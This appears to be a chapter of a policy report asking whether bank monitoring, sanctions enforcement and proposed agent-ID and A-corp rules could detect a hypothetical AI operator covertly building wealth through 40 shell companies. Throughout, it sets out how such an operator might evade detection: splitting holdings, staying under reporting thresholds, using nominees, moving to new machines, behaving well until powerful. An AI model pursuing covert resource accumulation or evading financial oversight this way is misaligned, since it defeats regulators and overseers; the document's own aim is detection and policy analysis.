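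Even a well-designed monitoring rule would have missed an AI-run firm that paid its bills through the transfers TD did not monitor. The networks that prosecutors described were conspicuous, and one deposited huge amounts of cash at branches. Employees could see this and still did not stop it.

TD was an extreme case, but regulators have fined virtually every large US and western European bank for laundering violations, according to Global Anticorruption Blog's *Are Money Laundering Laws of Any Value?* (2025). It adds that the fines seem to raise share prices, if they affect them at all, perhaps because investors are glad the matter is settled. If fines don't hurt share prices, shareholders may not press banks much to improve, and the Takáts model would describe a bank's compliance department better than its board.

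### How much money the system stops

Ronald Pol's *Anti-money laundering* (2020) gives the lowest estimate, putting the effect of anti-money-laundering policy on criminal finances at less than 0.1%. Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021) quotes the figures behind this: authorities recover about $3 billion of an estimated $3 trillion a year, while banks and other businesses spend more than $300 billion on compliance. Judge and Kashyap cite a United Nations estimate of 0.2% and a Europol estimate of 1.1%.

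Nobody knows how much criminal money exists, so all of these percentages are rough. They also can't measure deterrence. A country that seized 1% of the criminal money it had left would get the same score whether it had scared off nine-tenths of its launderers or none. Pol himself called the rate an "interim proxy" in an earlier article, *Uncomfortable truths?*. Judge and Kashyap accept these objections but still think the estimates are low enough to show that the system has plenty of room to improve.

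Figures on how often authorities follow up on reports are more useful here, because covert accumulation needn't involve criminal money. Europol reported in 2017 that authorities investigated about 10% of reports further. In Denmark, fewer than half of the roughly 80,000 reports filed in 2023 received any follow-up, according to Axelsen and colleagues. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large US banks, surveyed 19 of them and found that in 2017 they reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed 640,000 suspicious activity reports. At the median bank, law enforcement followed up on 4% of the reports.

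The banks surveyed would like lighter duties, and investigators can use a report without telling the bank. But the survey fits the general picture, in which banks discard most alerts and the authorities discard most of the reports that banks file.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, hasn't been able to establish how many reports lead to action. Its *Anti-Money Laundering* (2024) found no complete data on the results of illicit finance investigations, and each agency keeps its own count. FinCEN's surveys of law enforcement had response rates of only 2% to 10%. FinCEN now says that 91% of the roughly 1,400 users who answered its latest survey find the data valuable, but users who find the data useless may be less likely to answer.

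### What the archive is good for

Defenders of the system say its main value is as an archive, because investigators who already have a suspect can look up years of reports about that person, including ones nobody acted on at the time. IRS criminal investigators searched the data in 94% of their cases in the 2025 fiscal year. In almost 89% of the cases they opened, banks or other firms had already filed at least one report about the main subject. That figure includes routine reports of large cash transactions, which are little evidence that a bank was suspicious.

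Only 11.7% of the investigations began with a filing. This figure is more relevant to the 40 companies because no investigator suspects them yet. It is still a respectable share, since more than one in ten cases might not have existed without the reports. But the IRS mainly pursues tax crimes and laundering, so its investigators would find little to pursue in a firm that paid its taxes.

FinCEN also searches the archive for wider patterns, usually long after the event. In August 2026 it published an analysis of 67,540 reports from 2023 to 2025 on suspected human smuggling, according to Orrick (2026). Compliance Week's *FinCEN flags $9 billion in Iranian shadow-banking activity* describes another analysis, of transactions in 2024 linked to Iran. Banks were still filing reports on those transactions in July 2025. An analysis like this might eventually connect some of the 40 companies, if their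 banks had found something to report.

Deterrence is harder to demonstrate. Judge and Kashyap say there is "no doubt" that the system deters some crime, and that investigations would cost more and achieve less without it. Nazzari and Reuter (2025), in *How Well Does the Money Laundering Control System Work?*, reviewed the research and found no evidence that laundering has declined or become harder or more expensive, but they accept that reports help to build cases against criminal enterprises. Maryland Today reported that Reuter called the overall results "somewhere between disappointing and wretched".

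These positions differ less than they seem to. A system can help convict people after the police have noticed them without discouraging the rest.

The response to an IRS offer on secret foreign accounts suggests that fear of exposure can lead people to disclose hidden wealth, which seizure figures would not count. In 2009 the IRS offered lower penalties to Americans who disclosed such accounts. Over the following years, more than 100,000 taxpayers came forward under this and related programs and paid more than $11 billion in tax, interest and penalties. Judge and Kashyap point out that the response also showed how much had gone undetected. A similar offer might lead an honest principal to come forward after discovering what an agent had been doing. An agent with no principal would have less to fear from the penalties and nobody to accept the offer for it.

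### Machine learning and shared data

Banks could reduce false alarms with better software or more data. Software that learns from past cases could replace fixed rules, though El Harras and Salahddine report that this is still more an aspiration than a reality. Google, which sells such software, said in 2023 that its system helped HSBC find two to four times as much confirmed suspicious activity while cutting alerts by more than 60%. That claim covers only one bank, and even if every bank got the same result, about 40,000 of the 100,000 false alerts would remain.

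Software that learns patterns from past cases is also weak here, because there are no confirmed cases of covert accumulation by AI to train it on. Software that flags anything unusual would avoid this problem, but it would also flag honest customers with unusual habits.

AI agents could instead reduce the work of checking false alarms. Axelsen and colleagues built a prototype with a Danish financial start-up in which agents investigate alerts and draft reports. They tested it on data from OpenSea, a market for digital collectibles, where 816,227 transactions produced more than three million alerts because one trade could trigger several. In one case file, the system described two wallets that repeatedly traded with each other for $60 to $65, which suggested fake trading to inflate prices. The researchers didn't know which trades were criminal, so the test doesn't show how often the agents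 were right.

If a reliable agent could dismiss 99% of the false alerts and keep 90% of the true ones, the first row of the earlier table would fall to 1,000 false alerts and 162 true ones. But the operator's agents would be good at answering a bank's questions promptly and producing orderly paperwork, and an explanation that satisfies a human analyst may also get past an automated reviewer.

Pooling data addresses a different problem, which is that each bank sees only its own customers. Project Aurora, run by the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation of central banks, tested pooling on artificial data in 2023. Combining banks' data and analysing networks of payments detected up to three times as much money laundering as separate banks did using rules, with up to 80% fewer false alarms. The researchers had planted the laundering in the data, so real criminals might be harder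 to find.

US banks can share information about suspected money laundering with each other, and about 7,200 financial firms have registered to do so. But only about 65,480 suspicious activity reports mentioned such sharing in the 2025 fiscal year, roughly 1.4% of the total. Five Dutch banks searched their combined payments through a joint company, but stopped after the EU agreed rules that, partly for privacy reasons, limit what banks may share.

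### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

To reduce paperwork, US regulators told banks in October 2025 that they don't have to document every decision not to file a report. Banks also don't have to review a customer separately after a report to see whether the suspicious activity has continued. This should free analysts for better work, but it also means that a bank might not look more closely at one of the 40 companies after first reporting it.

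In April 2026 FinCEN (2026) proposed judging banks' programs by how effective they are. According to Paul, Weiss, banks could get credit for using AI or federated learning, which trains a shared model without combining the banks' raw data. The proposal would take effect a year after FinCEN adopted a final version. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, notes that FinCEN concedes no firm can detect and report every illicit transaction. If examiners accept this in practice, banks will have less reason to file unnecessary reports. Banks also need to learn which reports helped before they can choose better what to report, but K2 Integrity, a consultancy, points out that the proposal leaves out changes to the reports themselves and to what law enforcement tells banks about their use.

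FinCEN has also postponed until January 2028 a rule that would require many investment advisers to file suspicious activity reports. Until then, an adviser that managed an AI operator's money would not have to file them, although its bank and broker would.

The EU is moving towards faster intervention. Its new Anti-Money Laundering Authority began work in July 2025 and will directly supervise about 40 of the riskiest financial firms from 2028. From July 2027, an EU regulation will generally require a bank to hold a suspicious payment until it has reported it. The bank can then make the payment if the financial intelligence unit hasn't objected within three working days. This would stop the operator from moving money freely while a bank wrote its report, but only for payments the bank had already recognised as suspicious.

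### If the money is lawfully earned

Most of this assumes the money came from crime. Suppose the 40 companies earned everything by selling software, paid their taxes and spent the profits on shares and computing power. These payments could all look ordinary. Getting rich isn't an offence, and a bank has no duty to report a customer just for being run by AI.

Automated payments would not necessarily stand out either. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review of the security of AI agents in commerce, describes payment systems that let an agent buy data or computing power as part of an ordinary web request, with no human approving each purchase. As more honest firms use these systems, frequent small payments at all hours will become a weaker reason for suspicion.

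Monitoring software also judges customers partly by their own past behaviour. This could help when an agent starts to exceed its instructions in a long-established account, because its payments would differ from the owner's earlier ones. But if an agent has run the account since it opened, the account's history shows only the agent's behaviour, and a slow increase in activity would look like a growing business.

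A human operator who hid behind 40 nominees would be more exposed, because the nominees would have to lie to their banks. Those lies could give a bank grounds for a report even if the money was clean. But the payments alone might not reveal the lies, so the bank would have to discover them through identity checks or shared log-ins. An investigator would also struggle to use the request that goes to thousands of financial firms, since it requires credible evidence of money laundering or terrorism.

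FinCEN could ask banks to look for covert AI operators. It regularly publishes warning signs for particular threats, and banks respond to them. In 2022 it examined 7,000 reports and found 454 about transactions linked to Russian oligarchs, officials and other sanctioned people. Most of the 454 referred to its earlier guidance. But those banks had names to check, whereas a warning about AI operators would have to describe behaviour. If it mentioned only round-the-clock payments and fast growth, banks worried about fines would report thousands of honest firms that let software pay their bills.

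## What sanctions evasion shows about control spread across many companies

A government under sanctions, which are legal bans on dealing with named countries, companies or people, has a similar problem to the operator of the 40 companies. It needs many businesses to follow its orders while each appears independent. Investigators have spent years connecting such businesses to the states behind them, so their cases are the closest available evidence of how long one director can control such a network undetected. But the cases include only networks that somebody found, and they show when governments acted publicly, which may be long after officials first became suspicious.

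### North Korea's ships

Ocean Maritime Management operated cargo ships for North Korea through dozens of shell companies around the world, according to *Beware the Robots*, a 2025 commentary from the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank. In July 2013 Panama stopped one of the company's ships, the Chong Chon Gang, on suspicion of carrying drugs. Inspectors found Cuban weapons, including two fighter jets, under sacks of sugar. The UN Security Council sanctioned the company a year later.

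Between 2009 and 2013, a shipping agent in Singapore sent 605 payments worth about $40 million for North Korean clients. A court later convicted the agent of running an unlicensed remittance business, but investigators knew where to look only after the search of one ship.

By early 2015, the network had renamed 13 of the 14 ships that UN investigators had linked to the company. Investigators could still follow them because a ship keeps the same identification number for life. In March 2016 the Security Council listed 31 of the company's ships with their numbers. Companies also have registration numbers, but a replacement company gets a new number. If an operator replaced one of its 40 companies, investigators would have only clues such as payments and log-ins to follow.

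Clerical mistakes also helped expose evasion. In Arnold's *Algorithms of Evasion* (2026), a study for RUSI, a former member of the UN panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea recalls how errors in the registration of a tanker, the Koti, led the panel to networks it hadn't known about. The panel documented hundreds of cases of evasion between 2009 and 2024, when Russia vetoed its renewal. The networks continued after the panel ended, and a smaller group of countries has since taken over some of the monitoring.

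### Iran's front companies

Iran has spread control much more widely. Dozens of exchange houses and management firms in Iran work through thousands of front companies, mostly in Dubai and Hong Kong, according to a November 2026 US Treasury statement reprinted in Eurasia Review as *Operation Economic Outcast Disrupts Iran's Global Shadow Banking Networks*. The front companies receive and make payments for Iranian clients who can't use the international banking system directly, an arrangement US officials call "shadow banking".

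The most detailed account is FinCEN's *Iranian Shadow Banking* (2025), which covers 2,027 transactions from 2024, worth about $9 billion. 166 companies linked to Iran conducted 95% of the activity, and likely shell companies handled about $5 billion. FinCEN linked such companies to Iran partly because they shared addresses or trading partners with companies already under sanctions, or had similar names.

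Much of the money went from Hong Kong companies to companies in Dubai, and no American firm needed to be involved. The United States could see the payments because they passed through correspondent accounts, which foreign banks hold at US banks to pay in dollars. Farrell and Newman described this kind of surveillance when they wrote about financial hubs.

FinCEN's approach would not work as well on the 40 companies. FinCEN could compare suspicious companies with known Iranian ones, but an investigator looking for an AI operator would have no known companies to start from. FinCEN also left out transactions below $500,000, and those it kept averaged about $4.4 million. Each of the operator's accounts moves only $20,000 a day, so none of the operator's payments would have been in the data.

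Even with these advantages, enforcement was slow. In April 2025 the Treasury sanctioned a Chinese refinery that had sent more than $800 million to an Iranian front company between March 2020 and January 2023. In June 2025 it sanctioned dozens of shell companies that had helped to sell billions of dollars' worth of Iranian oil since 2022.

Sanctions don't seem to have closed the networks. By April 2026 the Treasury had sanctioned roughly 1,000 Iran-linked people, companies, ships and aircraft in just over a year, according to Kurdistan24's *U.S. Treasury Department Sanctions 35 Linked to Iran's 'Shadow Banking' Network*. FinCEN then counted another $14.7 billion of suspected shadow banking between January 2025 and August 2026, and said the methods had remained relatively consistent, according to Newsroom America's *Treasury's FinCEN Flags Nearly $15 Billion in Potential Iranian Shadow Banking*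 (2026). The monthly averages are almost the same:

$9 billion / 12 months = $750 million

$14.7 billion / 20 months = $735 million

These figures measure what banks noticed and reported. Banks were probably looking harder after FinCEN warned them about Iran in June 2025, so the true flow may have fallen. The Treasury says that Iran's facilitators increasingly fail to bring export earnings home and are stealing from the state. It has an obvious interest in saying that its sanctions work, but it clearly thinks the networks still exist, because it sanctioned dozens more people and entities on November 23, 2026 (Shalal, 2026, *US imposes sanctions on dozens linked to Iran's shadow banking networks*).

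One bank may have been able to see a large part of the network. The U.S. Treasury estimates that Banque Misr's business in the United Arab Emirates processed about $1.8 billion for 103 suspected companies between January 2024 and June 2026. The bank would not have needed other banks' data to find connections among them. The Treasury accuses it of supporting the Iranian regime, which, if true, would explain why it didn't look for those connections.

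### Remote workers with other people's names

In 2017 the Security Council ordered countries to send North Korean workers home by December 2019. Arnold describes how North Korea deployed thousands of IT workers to take remote jobs with foreign companies after the pandemic closed its borders. According to US guidance from 2022, one worker could earn up to $300,000 a year. These workers are the closest match to AI agents, because their employers know them only through a screen and some paperwork.

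In the best-documented case, an Arizona woman helped workers get jobs at 309 American companies and earn about $17 million. The scheme began in October 2020. When agents searched her home three years later, they found more than 90 laptops, which employers had issued to workers they thought were in the United States. In July 2025 a judge sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison.

The scheme used 68 stolen American identities, each with an average of four or five employers. An employer would see one worker with plausible papers. The tax authorities, which receive wage reports from every employer, were better placed to notice that one person seemed to have several jobs. Archegos's banks had a similar problem, because each could see only its own part of the firm's total positions.

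The workforce survived the exposure of this scheme too. In June 2025 US authorities searched 29 other suspected "laptop farms" in 16 states. Arnold writes that, as governments warned employers, the workers began using AI to write CVs, invent online personas and change their faces during live interviews. RUSI notes that the FBI had warned about the face-swapping in January 2025. The technique is similar to the deepfakes that banks encounter when customers open accounts online.

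### Companies that sanctioned parties half own

If sanctions applied only to the names on a list, a sanctioned person could escape them by forming a new company. The US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) therefore also applies them to companies that listed parties own 50% or more of, a test that the law firm Fenwick calls the "50 Percent Rule". For any company,

counted stake = the sum of all stakes held by sanctioned parties

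and a company that reaches 50% becomes a sanctioned party for the purposes of the next calculation. The table applies the rule to five invented companies.

| Who owns the company | Counted stake | Does the rule apply? |
|---|---|---|
| One sanctioned person owns 50% | 50% | Yes |
| Two sanctioned people own 30% and 20% | 50% | Yes |
| A sanctioned person owns 50% of a holding company, which owns 50% of the company | 50% | Yes |
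| A sanctioned person owns 49% and chooses the managers | 49% | No |
| 40 nominees own 2.5% each and obey a sanctioned person | 0% on paper | Only if somebody proves whose shares they are |

In the third row, the sanctioned person's share of the profits is only 0.5 × 0.5 = 25%. But the rule doesn't multiply percentages along the chain, as a bank might when looking for a beneficial owner. Once the sanctioned person owns 50% of the holding company, the holding company's whole stake counts. The rule is therefore hard to escape by adding layers of companies, but much easier to escape by dividing ownership among people who aren't on the list.

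If OFAC notices the company in the fourth row, it can still sanction it by name. Britain and the European Union also count control by means other than ownership, so their sanctions would cover that company automatically. But their authorities would then have to prove who gives the orders, which is usually difficult.

For covert accumulation, a more basic problem is that the sum needs at least one sanctioned party. Nobody has sanctioned the operator of the 40 companies, and it isn't clear that anyone could sanction an AI agent with no principal. In 2022 the Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, a cryptocurrency mixer, including the blockchain programs that ran it. A federal appeals court ruled in 2024 that the Treasury couldn't block programs that nobody could own or change, and the Treasury lifted the sanctions in 2025. An agent's bank balance would still be property, so blocking its money would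 probably raise fewer legal problems than blocking the agent.

### The export-control version

The US Commerce Department has written a similar rule for exports. Its Bureau of Industry and Security keeps the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive certain American goods. These restrictions used not to apply to a listed company's subsidiary if it was legally separate and not itself listed. In September 2025 the bureau issued the Affiliates Rule, which extended them to any foreign entity at least half owned, "individually or in the aggregate", by listed entities (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025).

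This rule isn't in force. The bureau suspended it for a year in November 2025, as part of a trade truce in which China suspended restrictions on its rare earth exports. On November 5, 2026, it extended the suspension through January 10, 2027, when the extended truce also ends, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026). The bureau hasn't said whether it will change the rule before then, so companies have to prepare for a rule that may return as written, return in a different form, or remain leverage in trade talks.

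If the BIS Affiliates Rule returns, it will treat uncertainty more strictly than most ownership rules do. An exporter that knows a listed party may own part of its customer, but can't find out how much, may have to apply for a licence before selling, according to National Law Review's *BIS Affiliates Rule Suspension Extended but Uncertainty Remains* (2026). An obscure ownership structure could therefore block or delay the customer's purchase. But the exporter would still need a reason to suspect a listed owner, and each of the 40 companies would give it an unremarkable name.

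The rule also depends only on ownership. According to National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule*, a company that listed parties control through board seats or management rights isn't automatically covered if they own less than half of it. The rule doesn't cover American companies.

### What AI has changed so far

Arnold's study is the fullest account of AI in these schemes, but it contains much more prediction than evidence. He did the research between June and November 2025 with funding from the US State Department. He relied mainly on interviews with AI experts, and also used informal discussions, official reports and earlier research. The table separates what he documents from what he expects.

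| Activity | Documented | Predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Posing as someone else | North Korean IT workers used AI for CVs, personas and live interviews | False documents in quantities that overwhelm reviewers |
| Running shell companies | People made registration errors that exposed networks | AI that keeps large networks of companies in order |
| Moving money | North Korea and Iran used cryptocurrency | AI that changes its payment patterns to avoid detection |
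| Directing the whole scheme | AI helped with separate tasks | Agents that carry out a broad order with little human help |

The study's summary presents some predictions as if they were already happening. It says that states seeking weapons of mass destruction are beginning to use AI to find weaknesses in banks' screening systems, but the chapter on the subject describes only what AI "could feasibly" do and gives no case of a state doing it. Arnold quotes FATF's 2025 judgement that the evidence was too new to support conclusions, though he wants governments to prepare anyway.

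His prediction about shell companies is the most relevant here and has a reasonable basis. Someone has to file each company's paperwork correctly and keep its story consistent, and people who manage many companies make mistakes. AI should make fewer, which would remove the kind of clue the Koti provided. But if one system fills in the forms for 40 companies, it may make the same odd mistake in all of them, and a repeated mistake is easier to trace than 40 different ones.

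Arnold also argues that evaders can train AI on leaked records and criminal forums, while privacy laws stop banks from combining their data. This is only partly convincing. Banks know which customers they reported and which accounts they closed. Suspicious activity reports are confidential, so an evader usually learns that a payment looked suspicious only when something goes wrong. Arnold suggests that evaders could learn by testing the system repeatedly, but each failed attempt also gives the bank information.

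He proposes an automatic freeze when software sends money through too many countries too fast, such as ten countries in ten seconds. A freeze might stop a panicked operator from emptying its accounts, but not one that builds up shares over a year. He also wants identity checks for customers who rent large amounts of computing power.

### What a state has that an AI may lack

Iran's exchange houses operate from a country whose police won't arrest their managers for the United States, so when the Treasury sanctions their front companies abroad, the managers can set up new ones. But an AI agent runs on somebody's computers, and an investigator who finds those computers can have them switched off if their owner lives within reach of a court. The agent could move to new machines first, though the models in AISI's tests were bad at this.

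States can also survive failed schemes. North Korea has been under UN sanctions since 2006 and has kept evading them despite seized ships and frozen accounts, because the government pays its staff whether or not a scheme succeeds. If an AI operator has no wealthy principal, a few frozen accounts could leave it unable to pay for the computers it runs on.

A human network usually divides knowledge among many people, so an arrested courier may know only one contact. But a single AI operator's records might list all 40 companies, and investigators who obtained those records could learn more in a day than from years of interviews. They would first have to know which machine to look at.

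These differences help the investigator. The most important one on the other side is that AI needs fewer people, and people talk. Suppose that each person involved has an independent 2% chance each year of giving the scheme away, through an arrest or a quarrel. With n people over t years, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − 0.02)^(n × t)

| People involved | Within one year | Within three years |
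|---|---|---|
| 40 | 55% | 91% |
| 5 | 10% | 26% |

The 2% is hypothetical, but the effect of numbers doesn't depend on it. AI can replace the clerks and managers of a shell network more easily than its nominees. If the 40 companies have 40 real people as their owners on paper, those people are still possible witnesses against the operator, though they may know very little, whereas invented owners can't be witnesses at all. Software also wouldn't embezzle money for itself, as the Treasury says Iran's facilitators do, although an agent that exceeded its instructions could cause similar trouble for its principal.

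Arnold makes a related argument about arrests. Police often try to remove the few people a criminal network depends on, who may take months to replace, whereas copies of an agent can replace each other at once. But a replacement agent still needs working accounts, and frozen accounts stay frozen until a bank releases them. If all the copies use a commercial model, its provider may also be able to cut them off together.

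Investigators of sanctions evasion have other advantages that would not carry over to a search for AI-run companies. They know which state they are looking for, what it sells and what it needs to buy. A proven link to Iran can be enough to block a payment, but proof that one AI system runs 40 companies may not establish an offence until their combined stake in a firm passes a disclosure threshold. Some of the best evidence in sanctions cases was also physical, such as the weapons aboard the Chong Chon Gang and the laptops in Arizona. An operator that holds only shares and bank deposits leaves no comparable objects to search for.

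A state could combine its own advantages with those of AI. If Iran used agents instead of staff to manage thousands of front companies, for example, it would keep its haven and its patience while employing fewer people who could betray it. Investigators would still know they were looking for companies Iran controlled, but they would not know whose companies to look for if the operator were private and based in a country that ignored foreign requests for help.

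## Requiring accounts and firms to disclose that AI runs them

Bank records don't show which companies AI runs, so an investigator with no particular suspect can't use them to narrow the search to those companies. Several researchers therefore want agents, or the companies they run, to identify themselves. Denton's register of agent wallets is one example. An operator that wanted to stay hidden would have good reason not to take part, so a scheme's value depends on who must declare, who checks the declarations and what happens to agents that haven't declared.

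### IDs for individual agents

*Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) suggested identifiers that would show whether an AI agent was involved in an interaction, and which one. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) developed the idea by proposing an ID for each "instance", roughly one user's session with an AI system, so two people using the same model would get different IDs. Each ID combines a unique identifier with other information, such as safety test results, earlier incidents or the name of the company that deployed the system.

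An ID could also record which agent created another. If one agent had created the agents that run the 40 companies, an investigator who found one of those agents could use the records to find the others. This would solve the linking problem only if whoever ran the agents kept honest records.

The company that deploys the AI system would normally issue the ID, and the bank or website that the agent contacts would check it. The checker needs to know that the ID is unaltered, came from the issuer it names, and belongs to the agent presenting it. Encryption and digital signatures can deal with alteration and forgery. An attacker might still attach a genuine ID to a different agent, so the ID also has to be tied to what the agent sends. Even then, the checker has to trust the issuer. If someone runs a model on their own machine, there may be no outside company to issue an ID.

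Chan and colleagues recommend only mild consequences for an agent without an ID. A financial service might limit how fast the agent could make transactions, but should still serve it. Agents with IDs might be allowed to skip the puzzles that websites use to keep bots out. Chan and colleagues point out that HTTPS, the system that lets browsers verify websites, became normal without central enforcement because browsers and search engines promoted it. That precedent is encouraging for honest agents, but websites adopt HTTPS to win strangers' trust, and the 40 companies already get that trust by passing as ordinary firms. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* lists how counterparties could enforce the use of IDs as an open question.

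### Know Your Agent checks

Know Your Agent (KYA) checks extend customer due diligence to software. According to *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026), they establish which agent is acting, for which principal and with what authority, in a form the other party can verify immediately. They don't establish that the agent is reliable, which needs separate evidence. Many business platforms already issue agent identifiers, but each uses its own format. If the 40 companies used several platforms, a bank could verify all their agents correctly and still find nothing linking them.

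Some developers are trying to make identification convenient. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) describes KYAPay, which puts verified identity claims and payment information into one digital token, so that an agent can sign up for a service and pay for it in one step. Mao and colleagues describe ERC-8004, a proposed standard for the Ethereum blockchain that would let programs treat payments by agents differently from payments by people. Few people were using ERC-8004 in early 2026.

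China has gone further by building a national system. He, Shan and colleagues (2026), who helped to build it, describe its design in *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*. The system was due to launch in the third quarter of 2026. A person proves their identity once, then deliberately links each agent to it. The Ministry of Public Security holds the person's identity, while the State Information Center, another government body, holds the link between the agent and a pseudonym. Neither body alone can identify the person, but an authority with the legal power to compel both can. He, Shan and colleagues admit that only organisational rules keep the two records apart, so a state willing to compel both bodies can identify anyone.

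If one person linked 40 agents under this design, the State Information Center should be able to see that all 40 shared a pseudonym without learning whose it was. Few of the other systems in this history could reveal a common operator so directly. But the person would have to link the agents honestly, and services that don't require accountability may accept agents with no credential. He and colleagues also warn about a "straw principal", a real person named on the record who isn't the one responsible.

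### A company that AI runs openly

Arbel and colleagues propose building the declaration into company law. Their "A-corp", short for algorithmic corporation, would have human owners and AI managers. The owners would register it and disclose their identities, and a change of owner would take effect only once publicly recorded. Like any company, the A-corp could own property, sign contracts and go to court.

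The owners would give an AI manager a private digital key, and a national registry would store the matching public key. The manager could issue more limited permissions to other agents, such as permission to view an account but not spend from it, or to authorise purchases of up to $100. When an agent tried to pay, the seller or bank would check its credential against the registry and check that the payment was within its limits. If it wasn't, the transaction would fail.

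An A-corp would be bound by whatever an agent did with a valid certificate, but anything done without one would not legally count as the A-corp's act. An ordinary company can sometimes argue that an employee acted outside the job. An A-corp could not make that argument about an agent, because the law would not recognise the agent as a separate actor.

This would give the law what Arbel and colleagues call thin identity, a link between an AI's act and a human. An investigator could trace a payment to the A-corp and then to its owners. The owners would normally risk only what they had invested, but courts could hold them personally liable if, for example, they had used the company for fraud. Arbel and colleagues say both that the system would publicly tie AI actions to known people and that a counterparty wouldn't ordinarily learn who the owner was. Legislators would have to decide how much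 of the registry the public could search.

| Proposal | Who declares | Who verifies | If there is no valid credential |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDs for AI systems | Usually the company that deploys the agent | The service that the agent contacts | Slower service, but no ban |
| KYA checks | The agent's principal or platform | The bank or merchant | Each firm decides |
| China's identity layer | The person who links the agent | The service's gateway | Some services refuse, others may accept |
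| A-corp | The owners at registration, then the agent each time it acts | Every business that deals with it | The act has no legal effect, and a mandate would add penalties |

Wyoming and Tennessee already recognise companies whose members govern them through software on a blockchain. Arbel and colleagues think recognising A-corps would be a modest further legal step, but they reject the anonymity that blockchain organisations often allow.

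### Why A-corps might become stable actors

Telling AIs apart, which Arbel and colleagues call thick identity, is harder than finding the human owner. They try to avoid the problem by giving agents a reason to group themselves by shared goals. Any agent needs money and computing power to pursue its goals, and the A-corp would hold both. An agent with the master key would therefore want to share it only with agents that had the same goals.

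In one example, an agent that wants to book a flight to Istanbul controls an A-corp, and another agent wants to book one to Copenhagen. The Istanbul agent might let the other compare prices for a car to the airport but not spend anything, and could gradually give it more authority if the two worked well together. If it shared full control too soon, each agent might rush to spend the money on its own flight. The A-corp would then have no money to pay for the computers its agents run on.

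Arbel and colleagues expect the surviving A-corps to be those whose agents pursue consistent goals. A court could fine such a company and expect its behaviour to change, without knowing how many agents it contained. This assumes that agents respond fairly consistently to penalties. Arbel and colleagues offer an online simulation in which language models respond to changing legal incentives, but a simulation is weak evidence about companies that run for years. They also accept that some badly organised A-corps would fail, and those failures could cost other people money.

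The argument has a larger gap where covert accumulation is concerned. It explains why agents inside one A-corp would come to share goals, but not why agents that share goals would stay inside one. An operator could register 40 A-corps, each with a different nominee as owner. In response to a similar worry, Arbel and colleagues point out that registration and capital cost money, and that AT&T doesn't set up millions of subsidiaries to deal with its customers. But AT&T has little to gain from hiding its size, and 40 companies cost much less than millions.

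Limited liability would also reward an operator for splitting up. Suppose it has $40 million and that courts catch half of all misconduct and can take everything the guilty company owns. The most it can expect to lose is

one company: 0.5 × $40 million = $20 million

one of 40 equal companies: 0.5 × $1 million = $500,000

Misconduct that would bring in $5 million is not worth the risk for an operator with a single company, but it is for one with 40. A court could reach the other 39 companies only by establishing that they had the same operator, which is the problem the A-corp was supposed to avoid.

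### Objections to the A-corp

Arbel and colleagues argue that a fine can deter an agent that feels nothing, if losing money gets in the way of its goals. This is their answer to the charge that they treat software like people, and it is reasonable as long as the agent can predict the penalty and take it into account when planning.

Another worry is that an agent might behave well only until it is powerful enough to misbehave, and that an A-corp would help it gain that power. Arbel and colleagues reply that such an agent would seek resources anyway, but less visibly. They argue that an A-corp would give it a lawful route that courts could monitor, and that other A-corps that depended on the legal system would have reasons to oppose the agent if it turned against that system.

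In this reply, the A-corp is an alternative to covert accumulation, and it works best for an agent that can meet its goals with lawful wealth. But Arbel and colleagues concede that the human owners might take all the profits as dividends, though they suggest owners may prefer to reward successful agents by letting them use some of the company's assets. An agent whose owners took all the profits would still have a reason to put money elsewhere.

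Critics also fear that A-corps could come to own much of the economy. Arbel and colleagues answer that the profits from AI have to go somewhere, and might otherwise go to a few technology companies. Governments could tax A-corps and redistribute the money, or restrict them through legislation. A-corps could undermine these measures by using their wealth to influence legislators, as human-run companies already try to do.

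### What the law requires now

The EU's AI Act requires disclosure when people talk to AI, but not when AI controls money. Under Article 50, providers must design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The duty has applied since August 2026, and a breach can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Chan and colleagues point out that people who receive this notice may still not know which AI system they are dealing with. California also forbids people to sell things or seek votes using bots that hide that they are bots.

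Neither law would require any of the 40 companies to tell its bank that agents ran it, because a payment sent from the company's software to the bank's involves no conversation with a person.

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency whose standards are mostly voluntary, has started work on identity and authorisation for AI agents. Bank contracts matter more for now because they bind customers. But their terms vary from bank to bank, and a customer whose agent JPMorgan Chase turns away can already go to Wells Fargo.

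### Whether refusing undeclared agents would work

Supporters of registration expect other businesses to pressure agents that don't declare themselves. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes a registry that ties each agent to an identified legal person, and recommends that organisations admit only registered agents. A company can adopt that policy on its own.

Arbel and colleagues doubt that such choices would be enough. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car never chose to deal with the agent. Some agents will present false credentials. Some businesses, such as sellers of illegal goods, prefer anonymous customers, and others would rather not check because it costs money and might drive customers away. Arbel and colleagues therefore want the law to require agents to register before taking economically significant actions and businesses to check. A business that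 didn't check could share liability for the harm, and anyone who presented a false credential could face criminal penalties.

A disclosure requirement can fail even if most businesses comply. Suppose 990 of a country's 1,000 banks refuse undeclared agents. The other ten could hold the 40 companies' 200 accounts, 20 each. Refusal would still help if regulators watched those ten banks closely. It would help more if the large banks that process payments for smaller ones required the smaller banks to make the same checks, because a bank that lost those payment services would be much less useful to the operator.

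But the operator might never need the ten banks, because Arbel and colleagues would not impose new identity checks on people who act for themselves. A company that claimed to be run by people could therefore open an account at a bank that followed every rule. Refusing undeclared agents stops software that presents itself as software, but to stop software that uses a person's name, a bank would have to make its human customers prove that they were making the decisions.

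Requiring a person to approve each payment wouldn't prove much either. If every account in the 40-company example made one payment a day, one person could approve all 200 in three hours and 20 minutes, at a minute each. The approvals would be genuine, but the agents would still be choosing what to buy.

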